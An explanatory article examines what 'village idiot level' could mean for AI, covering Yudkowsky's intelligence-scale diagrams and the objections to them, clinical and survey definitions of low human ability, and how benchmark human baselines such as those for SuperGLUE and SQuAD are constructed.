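# Has AI passed "village idiot level"? Defining and testing human-relative capability thresholds

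## The phrase "village idiot" and the scale it belongs to

"Village idiot level" is an informal name, used in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), for the bottom of the human range of intelligence. The usage comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, who put the phrase on a scale that runs from mice through people to minds far more intelligent than any person. To ask whether AI has passed this level is to ask whether today's AI is smarter than the least able person and, if so, since when.

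The phrase "village idiot" is demeaning and should be used only as a quoted label for a mark on a diagram. The neutral name for the abilities it refers to is "the lower end of the adult range."

Informed people give opposite answers to the question. In February 2026, the philosophy blog Leiter Reports asked its readers about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a post titled *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* One reader replied that they had for more than two years, the next answered "No, of course not", and another thought "human intelligence" was too incoherent a term to define. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, places AI below even the "village idiot" once agency counts, meaning roughly the ability to pursue a goal without supervision. These people may agree on every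 test result but have different abilities in mind, or be comparing AI with different people. The diagrams that made the phrase familiar don't specify which abilities or which people to use.

### The diagrams

Yudkowsky's blog essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contains three drawings of intelligence as a horizontal line. The one for everyday life runs from "Village Idiot" at the left end to "Einstein" at the right. Yudkowsky calls this view parochial because people deal socially only with other people, so the differences among people look like the whole range of intelligence.

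His own line starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein. All four are towards the left, and the line continues to the right without further labels.

The remaining drawing shows a scale that he rejects. He credits Carl Shulman with observing that some academics who talk about transhumanism (the idea that technology can lift people beyond present human limits) seem to think in terms of this scale. Its marks are mouse, chimp, "village idiot", average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein, and they are evenly spaced, so the step from an average human to a professor is as long as the step from a mouse to a chimp. Einstein is to the right of "transhuman", presumably as a joke at those academics' expense.

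Distance on Yudkowsky's intelligence scale represents difference in brain design. Einstein and the "village idiot" both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. They perhaps have some minor genetic differences, which he compares to engine tweaks. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart.

Yudkowsky (2006) had already given an evolutionary reason for this in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene, independently. Then only (1/2)^10 of the population, or 1 in 1,024, has the complete adaptation. A gene that helps only when the other nine are present then gains almost no advantage, so natural selection cannot build the adaptation until the other parts are common. All members of a sexually reproducing species must therefore share the same complex machinery,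 and individuals can differ only in smaller things. Yudkowsky likens the measured differences in human intelligence to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants", and writes that the whole range from "village idiot" to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human".

He offers less support for the empty space to the right of Einstein. He fills it with minds from science fiction, such as the Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and concedes that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. His better argument is that the human brain is inefficient, since it needs its full concentration and trillions of synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. Evolution shaped the brain for hunting and social argument rather than physics, so it is unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible in science. A 2011 web page, *plenty of room above us*,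 makes the same point with physical causes. Neurons fire slowly and a skull has to fit through the birth canal, but neither limit applies to a machine.

### Hofstadter's objection

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit and, by Yudkowsky's account, objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky reports no reasons for the objection and attributes it to a cultural gap, since Yudkowsky had encountered the idea of a Jupiter Brain at twelve. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, objected that this amounted to telling an AI researcher to go and read science fiction.

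Other readers of the blog gave their own reasons for siding with Hofstadter. One argued that if intelligence is a general ability to learn, understand and solve problems, then Einstein could solve many times more problems than the "village idiot", however similar their brains. Small changes in design had produced enormous changes in performance, and this reader thought the scale should reflect performance. Another reader distinguished automatic abilities from deliberate reasoning. Nearly everyone learns a native language, reads other people's motives and grasps how objects move without formal teaching. People might differ far more in sustained conscious reasoning, partly because the best reasoners have absorbed methods that their culture took a long time to develop.

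Anna Salamon, commenting on the same page, explained the disagreement most precisely by distinguishing two scales, one for how much design effort a mind takes to build and one for how much that mind can accomplish. The gap between chimpanzees and people is clearly far larger than the gaps among people on the scale of design effort, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. This is less clear on the scale of accomplishment, especially if one counts technological innovations directly instead of taking logarithms, which shrink large differences.

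Yudkowsky granted that the two scales are different and that his picture is less obvious on the second, though he doubted they would diverge as much as the commenters supposed. A sufficiently biased measure, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity, can make the gap between Einstein and anyone else as large as one likes. He wanted to measure whatever produces accomplishments, but accomplishments also depend on circumstance. If one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an asylum and the other were free to do physics, only the free one would look brilliant to historians. He also imagined a virus that killed enough high scorers to shift the whole IQ distribution down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, but they would be people who would have managed a fast-food restaurant in the old world.

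The thought experiment doesn't fully support his argument. It shows that a society would fill its physics posts, but not whether the new physicists would discover general relativity. Hofstadter's objection therefore still holds when we care about what a mind can do, as we do in most questions about AI.

### Order, width and speed

Readers have taken three separate claims from Yudkowsky's line: that minds fall into a single order of intelligence, that the human range is narrow compared with what is possible, and that AI will cross that range quickly as it improves. Someone can accept any of these and still doubt the next, so it matters which of them Yudkowsky made.

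He assumes the single order by drawing a line, and the essay doesn't argue for it. His 2006 chapter instead uses a map of possible minds, which has all humans in one tiny circle and no single direction called "smarter". Dmytry, a commenter on Overcoming Bias, showed that positions on the line depend heavily on which ability gets the most weight. If it is visual recognition, the chimpanzee, the typical person and Einstein land close together. If it is language, Einstein and the typical person are close together and the chimpanzee is well behind. If it is theoretical physics, Einstein stands alone and the typical person is beside the chimpanzee and the mouse. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the "linear model" of intelligence, while AGI Friday dismisses the objection as a quibble.

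The essay does claim that the human range is narrow, meaning that human brain designs lie close together and that there is much space above them. Both parts of this claim need a unit of distance, which a ranking cannot provide, because the gaps between minds can change while their order stays the same. Another commenter asked whether Einstein was 20 percent, three times or ten times smarter than the commenter himself, and observed that some scale would justify each answer. The claim is well supported if distance is measured in brain design, as Yudkowsky measures it, but it is an open question if distance is measured in problems solved.

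The essay makes no claim about the speed of AI progress, and its diagrams have no dates. Later readers added the timing. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) presents the contrast between the two scales as an argument about how forecasters should expect AI to progress. A forum discussion, *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, goes further and treats the width of the human range as determining the time between AI that matters to the economy and AI that could threaten human survival.

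Such readings rest on simple arithmetic. If AI advances along the line at a steady speed *v*, and the human range has width *w*, then AI takes time *w*/*v* to cross it. If the human range were a tenth as wide as the gap between the chimpanzee and the "village idiot", an AI that took ten years to cross that gap would cross the human range in one. The calculation requires a steady speed and requires engineering progress to be measured in the same units as the distance between brains, but brain anatomy guarantees neither.

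In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of the forecasting project AI Impacts disputes the inference at this point. She accepts that human brains are very similar, but argues that the most able people need not have a better design and may be better-built copies of the same one. She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of them fast and others barely moving because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. An afternoon's repair can make a slow rocket car fast, because nearly all the design work is already in it. An inventor whose first vehicle has just reached two miles per hour has no finished design to repair, and may be two centuries away from a rocket car.

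Grace's other argument comes from genetics. Harmful mutations keep arising, and selection keeps removing them. If these mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the balance between the two processes determines how widely people differ, regardless of how hard it is to design better minds. We then couldn't use the spread of human ability to infer how hard it is to improve an AI. She allows that the spread may still be weak evidence, since nobody knows how much of the variation mutations explain. Her argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, without giving a reason to expect a slow crossing.

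Readers who attribute the speed claim to Yudkowsky have some basis for it in his other writing. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, in its account of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes his prediction that AI might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence purely as the result of anthropomorphism". Observers who mistake the human range for the whole scale would see sudden progress when an AI crossed that small interval at its usual pace. Yudkowsky also expected jumps that really were sharp, and he calls them likely and "the dominant probability" in a passage that readers quote from the finished chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. There he had in mind an AI that improves its own design, which is a separate argument from the narrowness of the human range. In 2025 he acknowledged that he had underestimated the distance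 from the "village idiot" to Einstein.

### What a comparison with people requires

We can use dates to settle the question of speed only if we can tell when a system reaches a given human level, and we can't tell that from a diagram without units. The practical substitute is a human-relative threshold, a level of ability defined by what some group of people can do.

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are computer programs with often many billions of adjustable values. Developers set those values by training the program to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Because the model takes in and produces ordinary language, an examiner can give it almost any written test. Recent versions also handle images and operate other software.

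A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on the same items, and the reference population is the wider group those people are meant to represent. A result's percentile is the percentage of that population who score below it.

If adults average 70 on an imaginary test of 100 questions, a system that scores 75 has beaten the average. Its percentile depends on how the adults' scores are spread out. If 60 percent of adults score below 75, the system is at the 60th percentile, but the same score might be only at the 10th percentile among specialists in the subject. A claim about the lower end of the adult range requires a figure other than the average, such as the score that 95 in 100 adults exceed.

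For most of the history of AI, each machine that equalled people did so at only one task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts or read a letter. In a 2008 comment on Overcoming Bias, a reader complained that nothing in AI had ever grown from toy problems to human level except a few "specialised party tricks", such as Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought. A program that outplays every human at chess has passed the top of the human range in one skill, but it can hardly be compared with the least able adults, because even they can do many things it cannot attempt.

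A general-purpose system is a single trained model that can take on many kinds of task. Such models became available for testing around 2018, when OpenAI released the first GPT and Google released BERT. Both had learned from large amounts of general text, and researchers could adapt either one to a range of language tasks with a little extra training for each task. GLUE, a benchmark published the same year, scores a system across nine language tasks. Those early models handled only text. Their successors take instructions in plain language, so one unmodified system can take many different tests.

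## What "village idiot level" could mean

To compare a general-purpose system with the least able adults, examiners first have to choose which group of people counts as "least able" and which ability to test. The group has to be somewhere above the literal bottom of the human range. Some people with profound disabilities cannot respond to any written or spoken test, so a program that answered one question correctly would already be past that point.

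Whether AI has passed "village idiot level" can depend on how that level is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as people at most tasks. It applies rival definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but failed under definitions based on a psychological profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system learns. It remained undecided under a definition based on economic output, because settling it would take evidence that AI can replace workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, without an independent check, so the results are only illustrative. They still show that a phrase like "better than the average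 human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2025 that AI had arguably reached "village idiot level" only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, but he did not name a test. The phrase could be defined in at least six ways, and they lead to different conclusions.

### A low percentile on normed tests

On this definition, a system reaches the level when it scores above 70 on an IQ test. The test would be a full battery of the kind psychologists give to one person at a time, with separate parts for abilities such as vocabulary, reasoning and memory. The publisher norms the test by giving it to a large representative sample and rescaling the results so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About 68 percent of people score between 85 and 115, as the American Psychiatric Association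 notes. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean, and on a bell curve 2.3 percent of people score lower.

The main weakness is that the norms describe people. Someone who does badly on one part of an IQ test usually does badly on the others, so the total score is a fair summary of most people. A machine might have a huge vocabulary but hardly any ability to reason about pictures, and its total score would describe neither ability. The American Psychiatric Association warns that even in people, scores on the parts can vary so much that the full-scale score misrepresents the person.

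The cutoff of 70 is also imprecise. In *Hall v. Florida*, a 2014 death-penalty case, the US Supreme Court told courts to consider the standard error of IQ scores, according to The Transmitter's *Intellectual disability's introduction in the DSM-5*. An error of five points either way turns the cutoff into a range from 65 to 75, or from about the 1st percentile to about the 5th. The tests are even less informative below 70. *Reliability and Validity of the Diagnostic Instrument on Adaptive Behaviour* says that people with moderate, severe or profound disability are hard to assess partly because of floor effects, which arise when a test has too few easy items to tell low scorers apart.

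### Everyday functioning

Clinicians do not diagnose intellectual disability from IQ alone. They also assess adaptive functioning, meaning how well a person manages the conceptual, social and practical demands of everyday life. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) publishes one of the standard definitions. AAIDD's *FAQs on Intellectual Disability* gives three criteria:

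- an IQ about two or more standard deviations below the mean;
- a score at least as far below the mean on a standardised test of adaptive behaviour, in conceptual, social or practical skills;
- the appearance of both limitations before the age of 22.

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5-TR (2022), likewise requires limitations of both kinds but no longer requires a specific IQ score. The conceptual skills include language, mathematics, reasoning and memory. The social skills include empathy, judgment and keeping friends, and the practical skills include personal care, handling money and meeting job responsibilities. Clinicians grade a disability as mild, moderate, severe or profound by the impairment in these three areas, without IQ cut-offs, as Johns Hopkins Guides' *Intellectual Disability (Intellectual Developmental Disorder)* explains.

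An AI would pass this threshold if it scored above roughly the 2nd or 3rd percentile on an instrument such as the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales. In the Vineland, an interviewer asks a parent or carer what the person usually does at home, at work and with other people. The score reflects habitual behaviour over a long period, whereas an IQ test records a person's best effort on one day.

Scores for intelligence and adaptive behaviour can be far apart. *Intellectual Disability Profiles, Quality of Life and Maladaptive Behavior in Deaf Adults* reports on 29 people whose mean score was 67 on an intelligence test, 49 on the Vineland's practical scale and 41 on its social scale. Deafness may explain part of that gap. *Cognitive, adaptive and daily life functioning in adults with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, a study of people with a genetic condition, gives a clearer example. Someone with an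 IQ of 74 who needs daily help with washing and preparing meals counts as having a mild intellectual disability, despite scoring above 70. For most participants in that study, IQ and the clinical assessment agreed. Still, clinicians cannot infer adaptive behaviour from intelligence, according to *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence*.

These scales are hard to apply to a machine because they assume a body, a home and an acquaintance who has watched the person for years. Items such as brushing one's teeth don't apply to a chatbot. If examiners score such items as failures, every system without a body stays below the threshold whatever else it can do, but if they drop the items, the published norms no longer apply. AAIDD also tells assessors to consider the community environment typical of the person's peers and culture, and a chatbot has no such peers.

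### Mental age

A person's mental age is the age at which an average child does equally well on a test. The criterion for AI would be a chosen mental age, such as seven, and the test would be a battery with norms for children of each age, like the scale that the French psychologist Alfred Binet developed in the early twentieth century. Psychologists once used mental age to define the words that now serve as insults:

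| Former category | Mental age in adulthood | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| "Idiot" | Two years or less | Below 25 |
| "Imbecile" | Three to seven years | 25–50 |
| "Moron" | Seven to ten years | 51–70 |

The first two words were also legal categories. In England and Wales, the Idiots Act 1886 separated "idiots" and "imbeciles" from "lunatics", partly to ease their admission to institutions that offered education. The Mental Deficiency Act 1913 replaced it, extended institutional treatment to the "feeble-minded" and "moral defectives", and remained in force until 1960. The American psychologist Henry H. Goddard coined "moron" in 1910 from a Greek word for dull. The term became closely tied to the American eugenics movement, which wanted to stop people it considered unfit from having children.

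Professionals abandoned the three words as the public began using them as insults, and replaced them with "mental retardation", which had four grades set by IQ. *Crystallized and fluid intelligence of university students with intellectual disability* gives the bands as 55 to 75 for mild, 40 to 55 for moderate, 25 to 40 for severe and below 25 for profound. "Intellectual disability" later replaced that term. Rosa's Law made the change in US federal law in 2010, and the diagnostic text that the UNC School of Government reproduces says that doctors, teachers, advocacy groups and the general public now use the newer term. The purpose of classification changed too. AAIDD's 2002 and 2010 manuals proposed describing people by how much support they need, from intermittent to pervasive.

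The old official meaning of "idiot" fits Yudkowsky's diagram badly. It described someone who could not guard against common physical dangers, while the "village idiot" of everyday speech walks around the village and talks to people. The village idiot is closer to the category Goddard named, so taking the label literally could misplace the threshold by about 45 IQ points.

Mental age also misdescribes adults, which is its main weakness as a definition. A forty-year-old who scores like an average nine-year-old has decades more experience, and may have a job and a family. A language model fits the scale even less well, because it does not acquire abilities in the order that children do. An examiner could give the same model very different mental ages for vocabulary and memory.

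### Practical literacy and numeracy

Another approach sets the threshold by what people can do with ordinary texts and numbers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, tests adults aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and "adaptive problem solving" in its Survey of Adult Skills. Adaptive problem solving means reaching a goal when no method is immediately available and the situation may change. Thirty-one countries and economies took part in the 2023 round. Each skill is scored from 0 to 500, and the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* describes what adults can do at each level. The percentages below are averages across the participating OECD countries and economies.

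| Level | Literacy | Numeracy | Adaptive problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 (under 176 points) | 8.9% of adults. They can tell whether a sentence makes sense and find a single word or number in a very short text. | 8.6%. They can solve one-step problems with whole numbers, set out in pictures or a simple layout. | 7.7%. They can solve very simple, unchanging problems, usually in one step, with explicit support. |
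| Level 1 (176 to under 226 points) | 17.1%. They can understand short texts, locate information on a page and find the relevant link on a website. | 16.3%. They can solve problems in one or two steps, using decimals, common fractions and percentages. | 21.5%. They can solve simple problems that have one clear goal and little irrelevant information. |

An examiner could require a system to score 176 points or, more strictly, 226. In literacy, 176 is at about the 9th percentile of adults and 226 at about the 26th. The test would be the survey, including the component tasks that the OECD added to measure adults with the weakest reading and number skills more precisely. In these tasks, people judge whether sentences make sense, choose the word that fits a passage, identify quantities and pick the biggest number in a set.

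Both lines are well above the 2nd percentile. The mean literacy score is 260 and the standard deviation is 55, so a score two standard deviations below the mean is 150, deep inside the lowest band. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* finds that 31 percent of adults score at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy, ranging from 13 percent in Japan to 61 percent in Chile. Of these adults, about seven in ten have a job or are looking for one. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* finds that about 18 percent of adults are at or below Level 1 in all three skills.

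A low score can have causes unrelated to ability. In the 2023 round, 1.7 percent of respondents could not take the assessment because of a language barrier. The OECD estimated their scores from their background, and nearly all fell in the lowest band. Yet 31 percent of this group had a post-secondary qualification or higher, and 91 percent had immigrated, about half of them within the previous five years. A newly arrived engineer can therefore be placed in the lowest band. These respondents account for only 1.6 of the 31 percentage points in that band, so they have little effect on the total.

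The literacy scale has a more serious weakness as a test for machines. Developers train language models to do something close to reading a short text and answering a question about it. A pass would therefore be evidence that a model can read, but weak evidence that it has the other abilities of an adult with the same score.

### The least capable person in a job

In the debate that followed Yudkowsky's 2025 remark, one participant asked whether AI could yet work unsupervised as well as the worst professionals. The participant suspected that in many professions it could not, even where it was better at most of the separate tasks and useful as a collaborator. Therapy and tutoring seemed to be exceptions, as did other remote work that doesn't require heavy computer use or long independent projects.

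More precisely, a system meets the criterion if it does a whole job, unaided, at least as well as the least capable person who holds that job. The same participant found the 10th percentile of a profession easier to reason about than its worst member. The worst member is a poor standard because that person may be about to be dismissed, or may keep the job for reasons unrelated to performance. A proper test would give the system the same instructions, tools and supervision as a new employee and compare their work over weeks or months.

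The weakness of defining the level by the least capable worker in an occupation is that the threshold depends on the occupation. The least capable anaesthetist has passed years of examinations and is far above the average adult in most abilities that IQ tests measure. The least capable leaflet distributor may be near the lower end of the adult range, but a chatbot can't deliver leaflets, so the comparison must either count physical work against the chatbot or leave it out. Desk jobs are the easiest to compare with what a chatbot does, but employers have usually excluded the people whom "village idiot level" is supposed to describe from those jobs.

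### The same kind of ability as any human

Another participant in the 2025 debate rejected test scores as a measure altogether. This critic argued that people have transformed the planet, and that something about how human minds work made this possible. A program may produce the same answers as a person by another route, such as imitating human writing or drawing on far more stored knowledge than anyone has. If so, its scores are weak evidence that it could do what humanity has done, or that it could endanger humanity. A system could perform like a "village idiot" on every test and still lack what makes even the least able people members of a world-changing species. Yudkowsky had written of AI that was "apparently a village idiot", and the critic asked what made that a sensible description of current programs.

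On this view, a system reaches village idiot level if whatever produces its abilities is sufficiently similar to whatever produced humanity's. Others offered evidence that today's systems fall short. One suggested that models make up for mediocre intelligence with massive knowledge, and pointed out that people need far fewer examples to learn a concept. Someone who plays a thousand games of chess or Go improves much more than a program does from the same number.

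A defender of the programs replied that developers have had little reason to make them learn from few games, because a program can easily play millions against itself. Game-playing networks are also tiny compared with a brain, and larger networks learn more from the same data. The defender doubted that human success comes from a general problem-solving core. In experiments, human children differ from chimpanzees chiefly in how readily they copy others and recognise their intentions, and people rarely transfer a skill to a distant field. If copying is central to human success, a system that learns by imitation is less alien than the argument implies.

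The practical objection is that the criterion has no test, so nobody can say in which year AI began to satisfy it, and no result would oblige either side to change its mind. For this reason, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", argues that definitions should concern capabilities rather than the processes behind them. It adds that research into how neural networks work internally may one day make those processes measurable. Until then, supporters of the criterion can use a substitute such as speed of learning. The AI researcher François Chollet, as Aguilera Briones recounts, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, and built a series of benchmarks around that definition. But a benchmark of learning speed is still a test with scores and a human baseline, so it has the problem that the criterion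 was meant to avoid.

If every human has this underlying ability, it also cannot mark the lower end of the human range, because the least able adult and Einstein both have it. That fits Yudkowsky's line, which measures brain design, but a machine with a very different design might have no position on that line. The argument is a strong reason not to infer danger or safety from test scores, but it does not supply a threshold.

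### The comparison group in "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on a ladder of performance that can look like a ready-made answer, since its lowest human comparison is with unskilled people. The group with which they compare AI changes on the way up, however:

| Level | Required performance | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | People without the skill |
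| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Adults who have the skill |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Adults who have the skill |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Adults who have the skill |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | All humans |

The percentiles for Levels 2 to 4 exclude people who lack the relevant skill. In the paper's example of writing in English, the comparison includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

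Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 50 of whom can write computer programs. A system at the median of the programmers outperforms 25 of them and all 950 other adults, so "50th percentile" at Level 2 means the 97.5th percentile of the town. Now suppose 950 of the adults can read a bus timetable. A system at the median of those readers outperforms 475 of them and the 50 adults who cannot read one, which puts it at the 52.5th percentile of the town. Level 2 can therefore mean outperforming nearly all adults in one skill and about half of them in another.

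"Unskilled" also refers to a lack of training, not to the low ability that "village idiot" implies. A physics professor who never learned to program is an unskilled human at programming. Reaching Level 1 therefore does not show that a system has reached the lower end of the adult range, and a system at Level 2 in programming may have passed that point long before.

The overall rating depends on performance at most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar systems "Emerging AGI" because they judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They declined to specify what proportion of tasks a rating requires, but expected it to be very high and probably below 100 percent. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised the paper for treating breadth as a choice between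 "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they propose five levels of breadth instead.

### One woman and one chatbot

A hypothetical woman of thirty has an IQ of 65 and a mild intellectual disability, the grade that covers about 85 percent of people diagnosed with intellectual disability. She buys her own groceries from a list, takes two buses to work and has a steady job folding linen in a hotel laundry. She can read short notices, but a friend helps her with letters from the bank. Her case is ordinary, since limitations often coexist with strengths, as AAIDD emphasises.

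She can be compared with a hypothetical chatbot that has an excellent vocabulary and answers almost any written question in fluent prose, but retains nothing from one conversation to the next. This is a simplification, since many real products now save notes about their users. But Aguilera Briones cites a 33-author study that measured AI against human cognitive abilities and found a critical deficiency in long-term memory storage.

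| Definition | Ranks higher | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low percentile on normed tests | Chatbot, if most of the test is verbal | She is at about the 1st percentile, and its vocabulary alone would earn a high verbal score. |
| Everyday functioning | Woman | She looks after herself, travels, handles money and keeps a friend. It does none of these things. |
| Mental age | Chatbot on vocabulary, no clear answer overall | Her mental age would be about ten. Its abilities do not match those of a child of any age. |
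| Practical literacy and numeracy | Chatbot | She would probably score at or below Level 1, while it can summarise long documents. |
| Least capable person in a job | Woman in the laundry, chatbot in some written work | It cannot fold linen, or remember on Tuesday what the supervisor said on Monday. It might answer one-off customer questions better than the weakest clerk. |
| Same kind of ability as any human | Woman | She qualifies because she is human. No test can show whether the chatbot does. |

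The chatbot does best on tests of written questions that it can answer in one sitting, while the woman does best when the assessment covers months of ordinary life. Giving the chatbot a lasting memory would bring it closer to her on some of the conceptual and social items in the adaptive scales, and would qualify it for more kinds of office work. It still couldn't do her job in the laundry, and its literacy score would hardly change.

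## How human baselines are made and where they mislead

Any test-based definition of "village idiot level" needs scores from people who took the same test. AI researchers usually obtain this human baseline by hiring a small group to answer some of a benchmark's items, then reducing the group's answers to one number. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, beats this number.

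A "human score" can be the result of the best person available (as when Deep Blue played Kasparov), the average of many individuals, or the score of a panel, where researchers count whichever answer most members chose. Panel scores are common in language benchmarks and easy to mistake for averages.

### Majority voting

Suppose five people answer a set of yes-or-no questions and each is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake on a question makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right:

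- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

These add up to 0.942, so the published "human" is right about 94 percent of the time, although no single member of the panel is that accurate. A program that scored 90 percent would beat all five members and still count as below human level.

The gain from voting depends on how independent people's answers are. If all five know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100 and guess on the other 40, each person still averages 80 percent, but a majority of five guesses is no better than one guess, so the panel also averages 80. Voting can even lower the score if most people choose the same wrong answer.

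### The SuperGLUE and SQuAD baselines

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor to GLUE with eight scored language tasks and two diagnostic sets. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve. They measured human performance on some tasks themselves and took the rest of the human scores from earlier papers, so the overall human score of 89.8 mixes several methods. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) traced how researchers produced each human score. Most of the people tested were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

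| Task | People who answered | Share of test items | How answers became a score | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | Crowdworkers at or above the median in training | 3% | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| COPA: choosing the likelier cause or effect | Crowdworkers at or above the median in training | 20% | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| CommitmentBank: judging whether a speaker holds a claim true | Crowdworkers at or above the median in training | 40% | Majority of five | $23.75 |
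| Winograd Schema Challenge: working out what a pronoun refers to | Crowdworkers at or above the median in training | 100% | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| RTE: judging whether one sentence follows from another | Crowdworkers with at least 65% right in practice | 17% | Majority of five | $17 |
| WiC: judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | Four annotators without dictionary definitions | 21% | Average of four scores | Not stated |
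| MultiRC: marking every correct answer to a question about a paragraph | Four native speakers | 100% | Majority vote | Not stated |
| ReCoRD: filling in a missing name in a news story | 2,257 crowdworkers with a record of accepted work | 100% | Not stated | $3.60 |

Systems answered every test item, while people often answered only a sample. A random sample favours neither side on average, but it makes the human score less precise. On BoolQ, the panel scored 89 percent on 100 of the 3,245 items. With ordinary sampling error, the same panel might have scored anywhere from about 83 to 95 percent on the whole test. The best score among the leading systems in the audit was 92.4 percent, so the system's lead could be due to chance. People's lead on COPA could also be due to chance, since they got all of their 100 items right and the best system scored 99.4 percent on 500.

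Low pay probably makes machines look better by lowering the human score, because workers have less reason to take care. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the best system's 4.7-point lead over humans on ReCoRD. The evidence is weak, since the tasks differ in many ways besides pay, and the best system also beat the well-paid BoolQ panel by 3.4 points.

Screening, by contrast, raises the human score. Wang and colleagues gave workers instructions and up to 30 practice items, with the correct answer after each. They then admitted only workers who had completed at least five items and scored at or above the median of all trainees. Voting raises the human score further. But the systems had far more practice. BoolQ comes with 9,427 training examples, from which a program can learn how the people who wrote the answer key tend to label things, and nobody could learn that from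 30 practice items.

That extra practice matters most where the answer key is wrong. In one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. BoolQ's key gives "true" as the answer to whether a footballer can be substituted twice, which the accompanying passage doesn't support. Such errors penalise people who read carefully, whereas a system trained on similar items can learn the key's patterns. In CommitmentBank, for example, a claim that follows "I don't think" is usually labelled "false", although a speaker who doesn't think something is true may be unsure.

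In a 2019 study of GLUE cited by Tedeschi and colleagues, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed, and people's advantage over systems grew by more than three points on average. That result alone proves little, because choosing items on which people agree automatically favours people. But on some tasks the systems also scored lower on these items than on the full test, which is better evidence that they had learned quirks of the data.

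WiC shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Its four annotators scored between 79 and 82 percent, and the published human figure is their average, 80. The best system in the audit scored 77.7. If the human figure had instead come from a majority vote of five such people on each answer, with independent errors, it would have been 94, and the system would have looked far from human level.

However, their errors were probably not independent. Tedeschi and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen, and the majority disagreed with the answer key on three. Seventeen thought that "fall" had different senses in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", while the key marks the sense as the same. On items like that, the majority of a larger panel would be even more likely to disagree with the key. Six items are too few to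 estimate how common such items are.

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has a different fault, which lowers its human score. Workers read a Wikipedia passage and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered a question. For the first version, researchers collected at least three answers to each question, treated one as the human attempt and used the others as the answer key. Someone who highlighted "in 1912" where the others chose "1912" could therefore fail to match exactly despite understanding the passage. The recommended pace of five questions in two minutes, at $9 an hour, may have lowered the score further.

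For the second version, the researchers took a majority vote over about five answers per question, suggested that people spend a minute on each question, and paid them $10.50 an hour. The best systems led people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. The fairer scoring may explain part of the smaller lead, but the second version also added questions with no answer in the passage, so the two leads aren't directly comparable.

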